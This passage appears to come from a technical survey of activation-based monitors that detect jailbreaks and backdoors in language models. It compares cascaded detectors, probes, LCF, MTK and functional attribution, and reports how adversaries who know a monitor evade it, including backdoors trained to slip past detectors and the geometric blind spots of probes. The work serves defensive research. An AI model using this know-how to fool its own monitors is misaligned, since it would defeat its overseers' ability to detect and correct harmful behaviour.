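If the two stages make independent errors, the combined false positive rate is 15% × 1% = 0.15%, and the combined detection rate is 95% × 95%, or about 90%. But the errors may be correlated. Suppose 1% of normal requests are hard negatives, such as a nurse's questions about lethal doses. The statistic flags 80% of them and the classifier flags half, while both keep the same overall false positive rates. Hard negatives then contribute 1% × 80% × 50% = 0.4% to the combined false positive rate, and other requests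 contribute about 0.07%, for a total of about 0.47%.

| Design | Requests the classifier reads | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic alone | 0 | 95 | 150,000 |
| Classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 95 | 10,000 |
| Both, independent errors | 150,000 | 90 | 1,500 |
| Both, shared errors on hard negatives | 150,000 | 90 | 4,700 |

In the worst case, the statistic flags every harmless request that the classifier would flag, so the filter removes none of the classifier's 10,000 false alarms. An operator should therefore measure the classifier's false positive rate on requests that the statistic has flagged. In the example with hard negatives, that rate is about 3%, not 1%.

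*TrajGuard* provides some evidence that the two stages share errors. Its judge alone raised the false positive rate by 1.0 point, and so did the full system, which runs the activation score first. If the stages' errors were independent, the full system would have added only about 0.2 points. The comparison is rough because it involves only a handful of prompts and the judge read the answers at different moments in the two versions.

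The classifier also can't catch attacks that the statistic misses. LCF flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama-3, so the other 73% would never reach a classifier that checks only what LCF flags.

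## Resistance to adversaries who know the monitor

Most of the attacks discussed so far were not designed to evade a monitor. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can search for attacks that keep its score normal, and detectors that catch most ordinary attacks can miss nearly all of these. How much protection remains depends on what the attacker controls and how tightly the score restricts the model's activations.

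### What the adversary controls

Someone who writes a jailbreak or plants instructions in an email controls the prompt but cannot change the model. On a commercial chatbot, this attacker sees only answers and refusals. With an open-weight model, they can compute every activation and estimate the normal mean and spread from ordinary prompts, so keeping the calibration set secret gives little protection. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has both the model's parameters and the detector.

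An adversary who also trained the model can choose a backdoor's trigger and influence which activations it produces. The operator then calibrates the monitor on that model.

Telling a model to hide its intent is a much weaker test than using an adversary that knows the monitor. Instructing the models in Nyoma's bluffing game to conceal their lies didn't help them avoid detection, but that instruction was about not making the *user* suspicious. The models had no information about the monitor and hadn't been trained to evade it.

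### Fixed formulas and learned weights

To evade the monitor, an attacker needs activations that produce the harmful answer and score below the threshold. A threshold on a single number rules out few of the possible activations, so the absence of learned weights to exploit doesn't by itself make a fixed formula more secure than a probe.

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe's score, *w*·*h*, stays the same if the activation moves in any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to *w*. The activation's norm stays the same if the activation rotates. These weaknesses don't depend on training.

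Scores that combine many directions restrict activations more. In the earlier example, two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A norm alarm with a threshold of 30 lets the second coordinate reach 30, which is 300 standard deviations from normal. A probe that reads only the first coordinate puts no limit on the second. Mahalanobis distance with a threshold of 3 limits the second coordinate to 0.3. Like the norm, it is a single number, but it rises quickly when *any* coordinate leaves its usual range. Reading every layer adds more restrictions, because the attacker has to keep activations looking normal at each one.

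Even a tight restriction on activations fails if the harmful behavior fits inside the normal range, as in the earlier example where the model's answer reversed while the Mahalanobis distance stayed the same. Counting directions also overstates how much an attacker can do with prompts alone, because the activations must come from actual text. An adversary who trains the model has fewer such limits.

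There is a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers images that an attacker has changed slightly to fool a classifier. Suppose a system accepts every genuine image and never accepts a wrong label for an image within distance ε of a genuine one. That system can also label an image that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2:

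1. Search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts. The genuine image is in this range, so the search always succeeds.
2. Use the label of the accepted image. It lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the genuine image, so its label must be correct.

The search is far too slow to run, but it means that strong results in detection imply strong results in classification, which researchers have found very hard to achieve. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. The proof covers both fixed and trained detectors. It doesn't directly apply to jailbreaks, which can rewrite a whole prompt, but it is a good reason to ask how hard the testers tried to break a detector.

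### LCF against an adversary who trained the backdoor

Min and colleagues tested LCF, which scores the changes between layers, against an adversary who knew the full detection method and trained the backdoor to evade it. They used three kinds of trigger for the backdoor that makes Llama-3-8B insult the user. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that got past LCF and past a version that reads only the third-from-last layer. "Pressure" is the weight that training gave to evasion.

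| Pressure | Inserted word: LCF / one layer | Opening phrase: LCF / one layer | Instruction prefix: LCF / one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% / 97.0% | 2.0% / 98.5% | 0% / 35.0% |
| 5 | 16.5% / 90.0% | 4.0% / 97.0% | 76.5% / 100% |

Under moderate pressure, no triggered prompt got past LCF. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of triggered prompts got past it for one trigger, 16.5% for another and 4.0% for the third, compared with 90% to 100% for the one-layer version. This is good evidence that reading every layer makes evasion harder. Without an adversary, the two versions performed about equally well on Llama-3 overall, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference.

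Min and colleagues suggest that the attacker faces a natural ceiling, because the miss rates for two of the triggers barely rose between the last two pressure levels. They argue that more pressure would stop the backdoor from working. But the third trigger's miss rate was still zero at a pressure of 2 and then jumped to 76.5%, so a flat stretch between two levels doesn't rule out a later jump. The test also covers only one model and one behavior. It leaves out the refusal backdoors, on which LCF missed up to 30% of triggered prompts even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

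The study also did not test jailbreaks or prompt injections adapted to LCF. LCF's perfect detection of text injections was measured on ready-made attacks, so it does not show how LCF would perform against an attacker who knows the monitor but controls only the prompt.

### Neighborhoods across layers

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), against attackers who had full knowledge of it but could control only the prompt. MTK stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from a new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If those ten are also the nearest overall, the average is 5.5. If 100 harmful prompts are closer than all ten, it is 105.5.

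The ranks from all layers form a path, and an outlier detector trained on benign paths flags unusual ones. MTK therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it needs prompts labelled as harmful, so it falls between a fixed statistic and a trained probe. Its average AUROC across ten ordinary kinds of jailbreak was between 0.92 and 0.95 on four chat models.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted an attack to MTK and each of four other detectors. The detectors' thresholds were intended to give a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks each one detected.

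| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack, Llama-2 7B | Adapted attack, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | Trained classifier, last layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| SaP | Learned boundaries, one layer | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| MTK | Neighbor ranks, all layers | 95% | 76% | 85% |

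The adapted attacks on MTK still jailbroke Llama-2 72% of the time and Vicuna 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of attempts on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna both succeeded and escaped detection. They multiplied the success rate by the miss rate, which assumes that the two are independent. If the attacks that escape are also the ones that succeed, the true figures could be as high as 24% and 15%.

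They also tried 27 variations of the attack on Llama-2. MTK detected 85% of attacks on average, but only 29% in the worst case, where few of the attacks worked as jailbreaks. Each variation may have had only about 20 prompts, since 16 of the 19 detection rates below 100% match multiples of 1/21 when rounded, although the paper describes a test set with 500 attacks. If 16 of 21 attacks were detected, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 90%.

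A bigger uncertainty is how strong the attacks were. Ranks change in jumps, so the attacks could target only an approximation of MTK's score. This makes MTK harder to optimize against, but evasive prompts may still exist, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might find them. Even against ordinary, non-adaptive attacks of the same type, MTK detected only 19% when the threshold was strict enough to limit the false positive rate to 0.1%.

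### Responses to small parameter changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and, after each one, measures the loss on the model's original answer (how improbable that answer has become). It does the same for a set of trusted prompts. If two prompts rely on the same internal computation, their losses should rise and fall together.

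Suppose a trusted prompt's losses after four changes are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. A new prompt with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt, and one with losses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. The monitor scores each new prompt by its average correlation with all trusted prompts and flags it if the score is low.

The theory is that a hidden backdoor must use parameter directions that barely affect ordinary answers, because normal testing would otherwise reveal it. In an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to parameter changes on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger. Keenan and colleagues caution that larger models may differ.

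The tests covered three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B. The first responds to a trigger word, and the second to a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. The third also responds to a trigger word but was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Trigger word | Biography | Trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
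| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to equal length | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| Neighbor ranks across layers (TED) | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Reconstruction by a small network (VAE) | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because the adversary was not trying to evade functional attribution. The perfect score shows that a backdoor hidden from one monitor can still be detected by a very different one. Scaling the activations to equal length, a small change to the formula, recovered much of the lost performance, so the evasion was partly specific to the exact score the adversary targeted. Neighbor ranks also held up fairly well, which fits the MTK results, but the adversary hadn't targeted them either. Mahalanobis distance can also fail without any attempt at evasion, as it did on the biography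 backdoor.

Functional attribution is slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. These averages come from processing 939 prompts together, so a single request could take longer. The method also can't stop a request during prefill, because it runs only after the model has answered.

Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first and applying functional attribution only to the prompts it flags. An adversary who can evade the monitor would therefore avoid attribution too. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.66 and a 15% false positive rate would send only about a third of triggered prompts to attribution.

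### Comparing statistics and probes under attack

Adversaries have defeated both fixed and trained activation monitors by optimizing against them. Attackers also defeated the image detector from *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, and *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that training the detector on a wider mix of attacks left it weak against all of them.

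The results of Zhang and colleagues don't show that either trained or untrained monitors are safer. The trained HSF classifier detected more adapted attacks on Llama-2 than HiddenDetect's similarity score did, but neither detected any on Vicuna. The two monitors also read different layers and tokens, so the gap on Llama-2 may have little to do with training.

The evidence that probes withstand human attackers is stronger, because Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on thousands of attempts by people. But those attempts came from a fixed collection, so the attackers could not adjust to that probe's alarms. The test is a realistic measure of how the probe handles human ingenuity, but it is only weak evidence that the probe would resist attacks optimized against it.

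A probe has one practical advantage over a fixed statistic, whose threshold or formula is all an operator can change. The operator can retrain the probe on newly discovered attacks, though new attacks might still evade it, as they did with the retrained image detector.

The missing experiment would compare an activation norm, LCF and a linear probe on the same model, with LCF and the probe reading the same layers. Each monitor would face adversaries with the same knowledge and compute. The first adversary would control only the prompt, and the second would also have trained the model. Detection rates at a shared false positive rate would show whether labels help or hurt under attack, and how much of LCF's resistance comes from reading every layer.
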